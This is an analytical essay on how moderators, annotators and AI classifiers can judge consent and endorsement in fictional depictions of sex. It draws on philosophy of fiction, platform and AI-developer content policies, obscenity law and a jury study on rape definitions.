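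Genre conventions can also make something true in a story when the text doesn't mention it. If an author never says how the zombies in a story walk, they stumble, because that is how zombies move in zombie stories. Neither the real world nor anybody's beliefs about it determines how they walk. The philosopher Kendall Walton, who describes principles much like Lewis's two versions, regards them as rules of thumb and doubts that any single principle covers every case.

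### An old romance

Suppose a popular romance from 1890 contains this scene. Captain Hale takes Clara, a thirty-year-old widow, in his arms. "No," she says, "you must not." He laughs and kisses her, and she says nothing more. In the next chapter they are engaged.

Readers who fill gaps in the story with real-world facts will ask what such a woman was probably thinking. They will probably label the kiss non-consensual, because a refusal followed by silence is usually still a refusal. But the relevant facts are about women in 1890, and the label is less certain if propriety led widows then to refuse kisses they wanted.

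On Lewis's other version, the answer depends on what people in 1890 *believed* about a widow's "no". If nearly everyone took it for good manners, Clara is willing in the story, even if they were wrong about real widows. But a belief that men shared and women privately knew to be false would not be overt, so an annotator would need to know more than what male novelists of the time thought.

Someone who knows courtship romances may take Clara's "no" as a sign that the courtship is going well. In a Gothic novel, the same lines would suggest that she is in danger.

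| Where the reader gets the missing facts | What Clara's "no" probably means | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| The real world | She doesn't want him to kiss her | Non-consensual, unless the history suggests otherwise |
| Beliefs overt in 1890 | She has good manners | Consensual, if consent is a state of mind |
| Courtship romances | The wedding is a few chapters away | Consensual |
| Gothic novels | She is in danger | Non-consensual |

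Genre is better evidence of how the book will end than of whether Clara wanted the kiss that evening, since she can marry the captain without having wanted it. If propriety required every respectable woman to say "no" whether or not she was willing, Clara's "no" is poor evidence that she was unwilling. But an annotator who sets it aside for that reason still needs evidence that she consented.

Kathleen Stock, another philosopher of fiction, would settle the matter by asking what the author intended readers to imagine. If the 1890 author meant Clara to be willing, then she is. This test is easy to apply when the intention is obvious, but it gives the author a lot of control over the label.

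A novelist could publish the same lines today in a historical romance. The overt beliefs would then be today's, and the label in the second row might change. A classifier that sees only the passage cannot reliably determine when it was written.

### What fiction makes easier and harder

Novels often give readers direct access to characters' thoughts, which is a large advantage over any court's evidence. If an all-knowing narrator says that a character is afraid, then that is normally true in the story, and Walton would consider it a "silly question" to ask how the narrator found out.

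Irony makes it harder to tell what is true in a story. Suppose the narrator of THE RENT remarks that the tenant "was perfectly at liberty to refuse, as her landlord reminded her while he filled in the eviction notice". The narrator means that she was not free to refuse, so a program that takes "at liberty to refuse" literally will mistake coercion for consent.

Novelists also leave scenes out. If one chapter ends with a couple at a bedroom door and the next begins at breakfast, readers of a cheerful love story will assume both were willing, much as they assume that Holmes has a liver. Readers of a thriller about a woman who can't remember the night before shouldn't assume that.

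Then there are unreliable narrators. In 1961 the critic Wayne Booth called a narrator unreliable when he doesn't speak or act in accordance with the norms of the work. This is rather vague, and Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, replaced it with three more specific tests:

- *Verbal tics.* The narrator hedges, protests too much, or admits to a poor memory.
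- *Contradiction.* Another character gives a different version of events, or the narrator recalls an unreliable past self and shows no sign of having changed.
- *Stock types.* The narrator resembles a familiar unreliable character, such as the naïf who is blind to wrongs or the rogue who justifies himself cleverly.

Ten annotators trained in English literature applied these tests to 817 short first-person texts, including 499 excerpts from fiction. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.75, which is high for a judgment this subtle. But the tests are close to a checklist, and two people can agree that a narrator hedges without agreeing about what happened. Brei and colleagues also tested six language models and concluded that the task was very challenging. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that result is a poor guide to current systems.

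### How another chapter can reverse a label

In THE NARRATOR, a man reports that his silent employee plainly wanted him. He doesn't hedge, and nobody else speaks to contradict him, so he passes two of the three tests. He might fail the third as a naïf, but the passage gives little evidence either way. Brei and colleagues assume that a narrator is reliable until something in the text suggests otherwise. That default is sensible for the hotel reviews in their collection but bad for a man with an obvious motive for believing that his employee wanted him. They also exclude narrators who lie on purpose, but the label should be the same whether he is lying or has fooled himself.

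Lewis's approach handles such a man well once the reader has recognised him. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, an old stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. The singer is pretending to be a boaster, so what is true in the song is that a stockman tells a pack of lies. Similarly, if the employer is deluded, it is true in his story that he *says* she wanted him, and whether she did remains open. (Even if he is right, wanting is not consenting.)

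Other chapters may show whether he is deluded. If he mistook a waitress's politeness for desire at lunch, readers will doubt what he reports about the evening. The employee may also give her own version of the evening later in the book, and whether the same passage depicts consent can depend on what she writes. If she writes that she had decided to spend the night with him and was too happy to talk, the passage looks consensual, at least on the mental account and apart from any worry about his power over her job. If she writes that she was too frightened to speak, it is non-consensual.

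The label for THE GAME can reverse twice. The couple's earlier agreement turns an apparent refusal into part of a game. But suppose the wife also remarks during the scene that she keeps thinking about Lisbon, and readers learn in a later chapter that "Lisbon" was the couple's safe word. Then she was refusing, with a word that no list of refusals would include, and the scene is non-consensual on every account of consent.

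The game is a fiction inside the novel. The wife refuses within the game, but in the novel she is only pretending to. Lewis admits that he can't explain how this kind of nesting works. A singer who pretends to be Ugly Dave *pretending* to tell the truth is obviously doing something different from one who pretends to be Ugly Dave *really* telling it, but both might use exactly the same words. Likewise, a wife who meant her "no" might use the same word as one who didn't.

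Maier and Semeijn's account of reading allows for such reversals. The reader opens a temporary "workspace" that starts with what they take to be common knowledge, and revises it as the story goes on. A classifier that labels scenes one at a time has no such record. Giving it the whole novel would help, but if an author posts a chapter every week, the chapter that explains "Lisbon" may not exist yet, so any label for the scene is provisional until the story is finished.

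Fan fiction borrows characters from existing works, so information missing from a story may be in the work it borrows from. Lewis allows readers to draw on what they learned from other stories, so a dragon can breathe fire in one tale because dragons do in others. If a writer borrows two characters from a television series in which one commands the other, readers will probably remember that, even if the writer never mentions rank.

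Authors also contradict themselves. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis first suggested that a claim is true in a contradictory story only if it holds in every consistent version of that story. He later preferred to count a claim as true if it holds in at least one consistent part. Suppose the couple make an agreement in chapter 4, but the author forgets this and writes in chapter 20 that they never made one. Under Lewis's earlier method, it is neither true that they agreed nor true that they didn't. Under his later method, each claim is true separately, but it isn't true that they both did and didn't agree. An annotator could reasonably choose "unclear" under either method.

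When a character is a child, the narrator's reliability doesn't affect the consent label. Humbert Humbert, the adult narrator of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, presents twelve-year-old Dolores Haze as willing. Readers have good reason to distrust him, but the label would be the same if they trusted him, because a child can't consent to sex with an adult. A classifier should therefore go by the character's age and disregard any narrator's claim that she consented.

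### Invented facts and invented verdicts

Humbert's claim fails for a moral reason, and authors seem to have much less control over morality in their stories than over facts. David Hume noticed this in 1757. He thought readers should accept princesses who fetch water from the spring, and forgive an old poet's factual mistakes. But he could not enjoy a poem if it described vicious conduct and did not condemn it.

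In *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality*, Walton (1994) separates several strands in Hume's remarks, including one about what is true in a story. If a medieval storyteller has a sick man recover after bloodletting, we may well accept that bloodletting cures disease in that story. But if a narrator remarks that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl, readers will conclude that the narrator is depraved, not that infanticide is right in Giselda's world. Walton thinks an author who is wrong about morality in life is also "wrong about the world of his story".

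Characters can still *believe* anything. In a novel, a planet's whole population can accept genocide as legitimate. Walton doubts only that they can be right within the novel. He allows that there may be exceptions, most likely in books where an unfamiliar morality stays in the background and the author never asks anyone to examine it.

Philosophers call readers' difficulty with invented moral verdicts *imaginative resistance*. Tamar Gendler describes it as a "doubling of the narrator", in which readers stop treating the verdict as information about the story and hear it as someone's opinion. They want to reply, "That's what you think."

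Brian Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004) extends the discussion beyond morality. In one of his stories, Craig shoots Jack and Jill for holding up traffic with an argument, and the narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* lists four puzzles that Weatherson finds here. Readers have trouble imagining that Craig did the right thing, they don't accept that it is true in the story, the narrator's sentence jars, and it may make the story worse as writing. An annotator deciding whether a scene is consensual mainly needs to answer the second puzzle, about what is true in the story.

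### Can an author make a coerced act consensual by saying so?

Imagine that the author of THE RENT adds the line, "She consented freely, and he did her no wrong." One might argue that this changes the label:

1. An author can give a character any state of mind.
2. Consent is a state of mind.
3. So an author can make it true in the story that a character consents.
4. If a character consents, the act is consensual in the story.
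5. So an author can make any act consensual by saying so.

**Premise 1** is nearly right, but it may have a limit. Readers of THE SPELL accept that enchantments can make knights fall in love. But Weatherson thinks that some claims, including some about mental states, can be true only if more basic facts make them true, and that authors can't simply add them to a story whose basic facts don't support them. Suppose the author describes the tenant crying, planning her escape and dreading the landlord's step on the stairs, and then says she was delighted to see him. Readers may balk at this as they balk at the verdict on Craig. The author can solve the problem by rewriting the details.

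Some philosophers dispute Premise 2 because they think consent requires communication. But an author can also decide what a character says and does, so the conclusion in line 3 holds on all three accounts.

The argument fails at premise 4. Line 3 concerns what Westen calls factual consent, which a tenant who chooses sex over eviction does give. But the act is consensual in the sense that matters only if her consent is also valid, and whether a threat of eviction undermines its validity is a moral question. "He did her no wrong" is therefore the same kind of statement as "Craig did the right thing".

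The author can still change the label by changing the facts. If the landlord tears up the eviction notice and promises never to raise the matter again, and the tenant believes him and then invites him in because she likes him, hardly any reader will resist the idea that she consents.

THE SPELL shows the difference more clearly, because the author has so many facts to invent. Consider three possible additions:

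- "The spell gave him only the courage to say what he had felt for years." This changes what the spell does. Readers can accept it, and his consent now looks much more like valid consent.
- "The law of that kingdom held an enchanted man to his word." Readers can accept this too, but it tells them only what the law was. Kingdoms can have bad laws.
- "The spell had made him willing, and so she did him no wrong." This leaves the facts alone and announces a moral conclusion. If Walton is right, readers can treat it as the narrator's opinion.

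Readers can resist a story's moral claim without having a firm opinion against it. Anna Mahtani imagines a story in which Lucy does something morally ambiguous and the author declares that she was right. Mahtani thinks readers will resist this although it contradicts nothing they believe. Similarly, if a narrator added that there was nothing wrong with Ruth and Owen's evening, even readers who had no idea what to think of it would want to decide for themselves.

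A labelling guide can therefore instruct annotators to take the facts, including magical ones, from the story and the standard for valid consent from the guide. If the narrator says nobody did anything wrong, that may still matter when annotators judge whether the story endorses the conduct.

### Why readers resist

This instruction is easiest to defend if readers *can't* accept deviant moral claims as true in a story. Walton tentatively suggests that moral properties depend on other facts in a way we may be unable to imagine being different. He compares morality with humour. If an author tells a feeble knock-knock joke and adds that it was hilarious, readers still don't find it funny, and they attribute the claim to a narrator with a childish sense of humour. Nobody has strong moral feelings about the joke, so moral disgust can't fully explain why readers reject such claims.

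Gendler thinks that readers are often unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine such things. Her 2000 article includes a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, and she argues that we can imagine this by attending to different parts of the story at different times. If impossibility doesn't stop us, something else must, and she suggests that readers suspect the author of recommending a view of the real world that they don't want to adopt. On this explanation, a romance might make a boss's threats harmless within the story, and readers would be objecting to what the romance endorses. But it's hard to see why anybody would be afraid of adopting a story's view that a bad joke is funny.

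Franzén offers another explanation in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, arguing that our real feelings still govern evaluative claims when we read fiction. We can pretend that dragons exist, but pretending doesn't replace our feelings about infanticide. This explanation also fits the joke. It suggests that readers with different feelings will reach different verdicts, so labels might depend on who is on the annotation team.

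Bradford Skow has proposed a simpler explanation, based on evidence. The narrator's stated reason, that the baby was a girl, is strong evidence that Giselda did wrong, so readers who have trusted the author about everything else stop trusting the author about this.

Some philosophers deny that there is anything special to explain. In a 2005 article, Stock argued that readers resist Giselda's story because they lack a context that would make sense of it. If every girl in Giselda's town faced unspeakable slavery, readers might see the killing differently. Weatherson answers that the story implicitly ends with "that's all", so readers may not add the slavery themselves. This seems right, and adding it would be another way of changing the facts anyway. The Crooked Timber blog post *Morality Tales* (2011) goes further, saying that fictional and real moral outlooks differ "all the time".

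Experiments give the sceptics some support. Shen-yi Liao and colleagues (2014) found that readers less familiar with a genre had more difficulty accepting morally deviant claims in it. In another study, changing the genre changed how strongly readers resisted the same claim. People may accept a killing in an Aztec myth that they would condemn in a realistic novel. This doesn't refute Walton, because the myth may contain gods who will destroy the world unless they receive a sacrifice, in which case the facts of the story differ as well as the genre.

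Skow has also argued that readers resist a moral judgment only when they are thinking about whether it is correct. His example is *My Side of the Mountain*, a boy's adventure story whose hero runs away to live alone in the mountains. When the boy's father finally finds him, the father is impressed and goes home without him. Skow didn't question this when he first read the book, but he thinks most readers would call it bad parenting if asked.

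Annotators differ from other readers because they have been asked a question about the story. A person who reads THE SPELL for pleasure may accept that the knight and the woman are simply in love, as people in fairy tales often are after an enchantment. An annotator who has to answer "Is his consent valid?" will probably notice that he had barely looked at her before the enchantment.

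## What platforms and AI developers ask a classifier to find

Few current rules would lead anyone to ask whether the knight's consent in THE SPELL is valid. Archive of Our Own (AO3), a volunteer-run site for fan fiction, leaves that judgment to the author. Wattpad, a commercial site for amateur fiction, bars coercion only if a story glorifies it. Most companies with rules about coercion in fiction combine questions of content, consent, endorsement and handling, but in different ways, so a classifier built to enforce one company's rule may be useless for enforcing another's.

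### A warning that the author chooses

Under AO3's *Content Policy*, the site doesn't remove fiction for being offensive, but every work must carry at least one of six labels. Four warn of specific content: rape, graphic violence, the death of a major character, or sex involving someone under 18. The fifth is "No Archive Warnings Apply". The sixth, "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", means that the work may contain any of the four kinds of content and that readers proceed at their own risk. Authors can always use this sixth label, for example to avoid revealing a rape in advance.

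AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* says the "Rape/Non-Con" warning is mainly for characters who are "clearly unwilling or otherwise forced". If consent is unclear, AO3 defers to the author. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), a post by the committee that enforces the rules, says the scene must also take place "onscreen", so a passing reference to a past rape needs no warning. Nor does the post require one for two kinds of dubious consent, "sex pollen" stories, in which a substance fills the characters with desire, and stories in which the characters must have sex or die. THE SPELL is very close to a sex-pollen story. THE RENT is harder to place, because the committee would have to decide whether a threat of eviction forces the tenant, and it might well leave that to the author too.

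A work breaks this rule only if all three of these are true:

- It clearly depicts non-consensual sex onscreen.
- It doesn't carry the "Rape/Non-Con" warning.
- It doesn't carry the label for authors who choose not to warn.

So a program that found every rape scene on the site would mostly be finding works that comply, unless it also checked their labels. It couldn't learn much from a warning by itself either. AO3 treats warnings as meaning "may contain" and never makes an author remove one, so a story about a picnic can carry all four. (Anyone who uses these tags as training data has to allow for this.)

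If the committee finds that a warning is missing, it asks the author to add it. If the author doesn't, the committee adds the label for choosing not to warn and leaves the story up. A wrong decision therefore does the author very little harm, which makes a rough rule easier to accept.

The committee says the founders chose only four warnings partly because a small team of volunteers could enforce them consistently. According to an early post on AO3, the warnings are meant to let users browse "with reasonable confidence" of avoiding those four things. Nobody screens works in advance. If someone reports an 80,000-word story and writes only "contains rape", volunteers who can't easily find the scene ask the person where it is, and close the report if they get no answer. A classifier could list the passages most likely to contain the scene, leaving a volunteer to read them and decide.

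Authors can also add their own tags, which the committee doesn't check. One of the best known is "dubcon", short for dubious consent. Popova reports in *Consent Isn't Clear-Cut. Fanfiction Can Help* that a fan-run wiki traces the word to about 2003, though *Star Trek* fans were writing such stories decades earlier. Popova's favourite example is the tag "slight dub-con but they both wanted it hardcore", whose author separates consent from wanting. Popova describes two kinds of case. In one, a person badly wants someone who has so much power over them that their consent may not be genuine. In the other, a person feels little desire but agrees to sex to keep a partner they depend on. Ruth and Owen's scene could be either, and "dubcon" would be a sensible tag in both cases.

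Other organisations use the same label more broadly. Homosaurus, a vocabulary that libraries use for LGBTQ+ subjects, includes "dubiously consensual sexual encounters" in its definition of *Rape/non-con (Content warning)* (2022). A librarian who followed this definition would put the warning on THE SPELL, although AO3 doesn't require it.

### Wattpad and "glorified"

Wattpad published new wording for its content rules in August 2026. The rules, as quoted in *Readers Are Freaking Out* (Parrish, 2026), allow explicit scenes between adults if the sexual content "supports the story" and isn't its main purpose. They prohibit "Sexual exploitation, coercion, or non-consensual acts that are glorified". Many users took the update for a ban on explicit fiction, but Wattpad said its stance had not changed.

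Parrish agrees that the rule isn't a general ban, but expects it to catch mafia romances, stalker fantasies, and stories about a powerful chief executive and his desperate secretary. Whether it does depends on what "glorified" means and which words it modifies. If "glorified" applies to the whole list, a novel may depict coercion as long as it doesn't glorify it. If it applies only to "non-consensual acts", any depiction of coercion breaks the rule, even in a courtroom novel that condemns it. The first reading is much more sensible, but a language model given this sentence as its policy could follow either.

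Wattpad and its critics could both be right, because a company can keep the same stance but reword it in a way that lets moderators remove more. The number of stories removed before and after August would be better evidence than the wording.

The rule about a story's main purpose has drawn more criticism than the one about coercion. Keisha D (2026), in *What Wattpad's New Rules and the Rush to AO3 Truly Reveal*, written for an advocacy group, argues that nobody can measure whether an author created a story "primarily for sexual arousal", and asks who will act as the literary critic. Keisha D also claims, without giving figures, that moderators have historically flagged queer romances and stories about sexual trauma as "gratuitous" before comparable heterosexual ones. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, cites Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content, which disproportionately flagged art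 by Black creators and missed actual pornography. That ban covered adult content in general, so it is only weak evidence about how a rule on glorified coercion would work in prose, but it does show that a vague category can lead to both wrongful flags and missed violations.

Software may apply these rules before a person does. Wattpad's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated tools that help detect violations and act on them, with human reviewers handling appeals. When a user reports a story, moderators can leave it visible, mark it as mature or remove it. The site had about 76 million monthly users in 2025, which helps explain why the company wants automation. In an older announcement, Wattpad also promised classifiers for messages that suggest grooming. Those messages are between real people, so classifying them doesn't require working out what is true in a story.

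Some authors responded to the new wording by moving their work to AO3. AO3 said that it has no plans to change what it allows and that the number of complaints about a work doesn't affect its decisions, according to *Archive Of Our Own Isn't Worried About The Wattpad User Exodus* (Parrish, 2026).

### Captions, survivors and readers who can refuse

Facebook and Instagram carry both fiction and accounts of real assaults, and Meta, which owns them, wrote its rule mainly for the real accounts. Its *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy bans imagery of non-consensual sexual touching, except in works of art that show invented people, if the caption is "condemning or neutral". A user can post a photograph of Bernini's sculpture of Pluto seizing Proserpina with the sculptor's name as the caption, but not with a caption that approves of the abduction.

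The exception depends on the attitude of the person posting, not on Bernini's attitude to Pluto. This makes the rule much easier for a program to apply, since a caption is usually short, while judging a sculptor's attitude takes knowledge of art history. The weakness is that anyone can put a neutral caption under a picture that eroticises rape.

The art exception mentions only imagery. Meta bans verbal descriptions of non-consensual sexual touching unless a survivor, or someone supporting the survivor, shares them. A later clause puts detailed accounts behind a warning screen and also covers people who share them to condemn the act or raise awareness. A novelist who posts a page from a book about rape has no real survivor to support. On a literal reading, moderators should therefore remove the page unless its context counts as condemnation or awareness-raising, even if the rest of the novel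 clearly condemns the rapist. Meta is slightly more lenient with film trailers, but only when "trusted partners" share them to raise awareness and without sensational context, and it may then restrict them to adults.

This is strict because a page from a first-person novel can look exactly like a real confession or threat, and moderators on a social network often can't tell which they have. Moderators on a fiction site can usually assume that the people are invented.

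Episode, an interactive fiction app whose users choose what happens next, bans any depiction of non-consensual sex and adds that the "reader must always have the option to turn it down", a rule that couldn't apply to novels. This second rule concerns the consent of the person playing the character. A program could check much of it without interpreting any prose, by tracing every path that leads to a sex scene and flagging any path without a chance to decline. Checking that the story doesn't punish the reader for declining would be harder.

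### What AI developers' rules depend on

OpenAI once used a consent label directly. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 included a prompt for the model to sort a chatbot's answers by sexual content. The unsafe category covered non-consensual acts, sexual violence and sex involving "power differences", such as incest and abuse. Erotic scenes between consenting adults went into a different category. OpenAI used classifiers of this kind to help decide which answers to reward during training. The prompt did not define consent or take endorsement into account, so an explicit scene that condemned a rape went into the same category as one that celebrated it. Read literally, "power differences" would also make an explicit version of Ruth and Owen's evening unsafe, even if Ruth had been hoping for it.

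Later policies mostly made consent less important. Companies revise these documents often, but the versions from 2024 and 2025 are good examples of the options:

- **OpenAI** treated erotica and depictions of non-consensual sex alike in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The models were to avoid both, except in contexts such as science, news or creative work where the material was appropriate.
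- **Anthropic's** 2025 usage policy barred sexually explicit content in general, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chat.
- **Google's** policy of December 2024 barred content created for pornography or sexual gratification, and allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.
- **Meta** released a classifier called Llama Guard 3 in 2024. One of its categories was for answers that enable, encourage or endorse sex crimes. Another was simply for answers that contain erotica.

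A developer that bars all explicit sex doesn't need to know whether the characters consent to it. Consent matters when a company allows erotica for adults, or when a scene is coercive without being explicit, as THE RENT could easily be. A version of THE RENT that ends before the sex would violate Llama Guard's categories only if it encouraged or endorsed what the landlord does, or helped someone do it.

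Even a small error rate would affect many stories. The percentages that Gupta and colleagues report in *AI Fiction in the Wild* imply roughly 195,000 requests for fiction in the ChatGPT conversations they examined, about 49,000 of them sexually explicit. A classifier that mislabelled consent 5 per cent of the time would be wrong about some 2,400 of the explicit requests.

Platforms that let users chat with invented characters have rules more like Wattpad's. JanitorAI allows domestic abuse, coercive control and manipulation in a fictional narrative "provided they are not glorified". But a chat has no finished text to assess. If a user and a program take turns writing a story about an abusive husband, nobody knows yet whether he will face any consequences, and the user can stop before the story gets that far.

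The most detailed written test comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, an August 2026 paper. The researchers wanted a model to learn values from the start of its training, so they had another model write short comments on about 51 million documents, following a written list of values. The list's section on sexual violence treats framing coercion as seduction, or the use of authority for sexual access as normal, as a violation. Fiction passes if its framing is "critical, empathetic, or documentary", as in a novel that depicts an assault to illuminate its consequences, and fails if it eroticises, glamorises or normalises the harm.

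The two halves of that test overlap, since a novel can be empathetic towards a victim and still eroticise the assault. They also fail to cover some scenes, such as Ruth and Owen's, which fits almost none of the six things on the list.

Another difficulty is that each comment appears at a random point in its document, and the model that writes it is given only the text before that point. If every point is equally likely and the consequences of an assault begin three quarters of the way through a story, three in four comments will come too early to reflect them.

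The researchers' instructions for judging the comments include the line "Depiction ≠ endorsement", a distinction that simpler systems miss. A comment on a story with a rape in it must cite the section on sexual violence, but the citation isn't an accusation, and the comment can go on to explain how the story treats the rape. The researchers therefore record the topic and the attitude separately, and nobody removes the story because of either.

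This table shows how the main rules use the four questions:

| Rule | Content | Consent | Endorsement | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AO3, "Rape/Non-Con" | Sex shown onscreen | Only if clearly absent | Not considered | A warning, or a label declining to give one |
| Wattpad's 2026 wording | Sex, exploitation or coercion | Yes | "Glorified" | Not allowed |
| Meta, social platforms | Sexual touching | Yes | Judged from the caption or the reason for sharing | Removal, a warning screen or an age limit |
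| Episode | Any sex | Yes, including whether the reader can refuse | Not considered | Not allowed |
| OpenAI's 2023 prompt | Sexual content | Yes, undefined | Not considered | A signal for training |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Sexual violence | Yes | Critical or eroticised | A comment in the training data |

### What could show that a story endorses coercion

"Glorify", "eroticise", "normalise" and "gratuitous" often appear together in rules, but they mean different things. To glorify an act is to present it as admirable, to eroticise it is to present it in a way meant to arouse, and to normalise it is to present it as ordinary. A scene is gratuitous if the story doesn't need it, regardless of how it presents the act.

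A story can eroticise rape without glorifying it. Fan-fiction authors use the tag "Dead Dove: Do Not Eat" for especially disturbing material. A fan interviewed for USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Dead Dove* explains that the tag differs from an ordinary trigger warning because the stories are usually meant to arouse their readers. An author who uses the tag on a story that eroticises a rape is telling readers beforehand that the rape is appalling, so it would be odd to say that the author glorifies it. A platform should presumably remove such a story if it bans eroticised rape, but not if it bans only glorified rape.

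None of these words can be applied just by establishing whether the characters consent. Consider two versions of THE RENT in which the landlord makes the same threat and the tenant gives in:

In the first, the narrator lingers on the landlord's hands and the tenant's racing pulse. In the next chapter, she chooses curtains for his house, and her sister tells her how lucky she is.

In the second, the narrator counts the stairs as the tenant climbs them. In the next chapter she sleeps in her clothes with a chair against the door.

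The consent label should be the same for both versions, but most readers would say that only the first eroticises the coercion or makes it look normal. The evidence for this is whose point of view the story takes, what happens afterwards, and the tone, though none of these is reliable by itself.

A story told only from the landlord's point of view may invite readers to share it, but it doesn't have to. Humbert narrates nearly all of *Lolita*, and the novel doesn't endorse him. Wayne Booth, the critic who defined the unreliable narrator, used the term "implied author" for the person whose values readers infer from a book's choices as a whole. A rule about what a story glorifies concerns something like the implied author's attitude, which can be the opposite of the narrator's.

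If the landlord goes to prison, that is some evidence that the story condemns him. But an author can admire a villain throughout a novel and have him arrested on the last page to satisfy a censor. An author who is angry that landlords often go unpunished can also let this one go unpunished to reflect that.

An excited or romantic tone during the threat is probably the best evidence of the three within a single passage, but irony also makes it the easiest to misread. A narrator who remarks that the tenant was "perfectly at liberty to refuse" sounds approving to a reader who misses the irony.

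The author's tags, the cover and the blurb can also help, since they often make it plain that a book is a dark romance. But they show what kind of reader the publisher hopes to attract, and a reader's arousal isn't a fact about the text. This is partly why "eroticise" is hard for a classifier to apply. The word may refer to the author's purpose or to the effect on readers, which varies from one reader to another.

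A labelling guide could break the judgment of whether a story glorifies coercion into smaller questions. Annotators could record whose thoughts the story reports, whether any character objects to the coercion, what happens to each character afterwards, and whether the narration dwells on fear or on desire. They would probably agree on most of these but could still disagree about whether the answers add up to glorifying coercion, so a platform would need to specify how much weight each answer gets.

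### Films, obscene books and pornographic images

Film classification boards have long made this kind of judgment. The British Board of Film Classification spent years considering Sam Peckinpah's *Straw Dogs* (1971), which includes a rape in which the victim at one point appears to respond to her attacker, followed by a second rape by another man. In 1999 the board refused a video certificate to a version that cut most of the second attack. In 2002 it passed the full version, partly because the second attack made clear that the woman didn't welcome the assault.

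Adding violence therefore made the film more acceptable. A classifier that added up scores for each scene would have rated it less acceptable. The board's examiners could see the difference because they watched the whole film and had time to argue about it.

American obscenity law also requires considering the whole work. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must depict or describe sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way. And the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. On the same day, in *Kaplan v. California*, the Supreme Court held that a book can be obscene even if it has no pictures.

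Consent isn't one of the three conditions in *Miller*. A serious novel that depicts a brutal rape isn't obscene, but a story about an enthusiastic couple could be if it has no serious value. A platform therefore can't use *Miller* to classify consent, and it can't apply the first or third condition to an isolated chapter either.

In the United Kingdom, depicted consent matters much more for pictures than for words. Section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it an offence to possess certain extreme pornographic images. Since 2015, the offence in England and Wales has covered explicit and realistic images of rape. The people must look real, but the scene can be staged. The section applies only to still and moving images, so it doesn't cover written stories.

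An image counts as pornographic under the section if one must reasonably assume that it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Keisha D calls a very similar phrase impossible to measure. Courts have applied this test since the section came into force in January 2009, which suggests that people can apply it at least to clear cases. But courts apply it to images, with lawyers on both sides, and the Act requires them to consider the context when an image belongs to a series. A picture that is pornographic by itself may therefore not be pornographic as part of a longer narrative.

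Newer restrictions may leave out consent. Wells (2026), in *UK porn site will revoke access to 17 fetish categories*, reports that a site would withdraw categories including "breath play" and "choking fantasy play" as new laws came into force in October 2026. The names describe acts, some of them explicitly pretend. A classifier could sort videos into such categories without deciding whether the people in them had consented.

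Written fiction in England and Wales does fall under an older law, the Obscene Publications Act 1959. The Act covers anything people can read, look at or listen to, and applies to publishing but not to mere possession. An article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely audience, though a publisher can argue that publication is for the public good because of the work's literary merit. Penguin Books won its case over *Lady Chatterley's Lover* under this Act in 1960.

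Prosecutions over text alone are now rare. In 2008 the authorities charged a civil servant, Darryn Walker, over an online story about the kidnap, rape and murder of a pop group. The case collapsed in 2009 after an expert reported that people were unlikely to come across the story unless they were looking for such material.

Guidance that the Crown Prosecution Service issued to prosecutors in 2019 contains the closest thing to a consent label in English obscenity law. It advises that a prosecution is unlikely if the material shows lawful, consensual acts that cause no serious harm, has no link to other crimes, and is aimed at adults. "Consensual" means full and freely given consent. Where the material leaves this in doubt, whoever produced it should make the consent clear. Actors in a film can do that by appearing before the scene to say they have agreed to it, but a novelist can only add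 a sentence to the story or a tag at the top.

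## Why readers disagree about the same scene

An author who adds a sentence to make a character's consent clear relies on readers to interpret it as intended. They may not, since people disagree even about what a repeated "no" means. Experiments suggest several reasons for this disagreement, and a better labelling guide would help with only some of them.

### How much a definition changes

In *Culture, Cognition, and Consent*, Kahan (2010) tested whether the legal definition of rape affects how people judge a disputed case. A nationally representative sample of 1,500 American adults read a summary of the evidence in *Commonwealth v. Berkowitz*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in 1994. In the summary, two college students, renamed Dave and Lucy, have sex in Dave's dormitory room. Lucy doesn't try to push him away, but by both students' accounts she said "no" several times, before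 and during sex.

Kahan randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group received no definition of rape, and each of the others received a different one.

| Definition | Favoured a guilty verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Traditional: force or a threat of force, no consent, and the man knew or should have known | 53% |
| Strict liability: force or a threat of force, and no consent; a mistake is no defence | 55% |
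| Reform: no words or actions showing free agreement; a mistake is no defence | 62% |
| "No means no": saying "no" is enough to show a lack of consent | 65% |

Kahan then estimated the effect of each definition, holding participants' other characteristics constant. Only "no means no" made a clear difference, making people 10.6 percentage points more likely to favour conviction than the traditional definition did, with a margin of error of 6.9 points. The reform definition's nine-point lead in the table shrank enough that it could easily have been due to chance, but with about 300 people in each group, the study can't rule out a modest effect.

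Participants' cultural outlook mattered more. Kahan measured how far each participant favoured a society with fixed ranks and roles, using statements on subjects from how to bring up boys to whether welfare cheats get all the breaks. People who moderately favoured hierarchy were 22.8 points less likely to favour conviction than people who moderately favoured equality. The gap was 27.7 points on whether Lucy "really did consent". Kahan's explanation is that people tend to see the facts in whatever way suits their group's values. Eric Carpenter later re-examined the result in *Patriarchy, Not Hierarchy*, whose title suggests a narrower explanation. That is plausible because Kahan's scale mixes attitudes to gender with attitudes to many other subjects.

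Men and women favoured conviction at the same rate, 58 per cent, but outlook divided women more than men. On whether Lucy consented, the gap between hierarchical and egalitarian participants was 34.2 points among women and 21.1 among men. A platform that hires equal numbers of male and female annotators could still end up with a team that all sees such scenes the same way.
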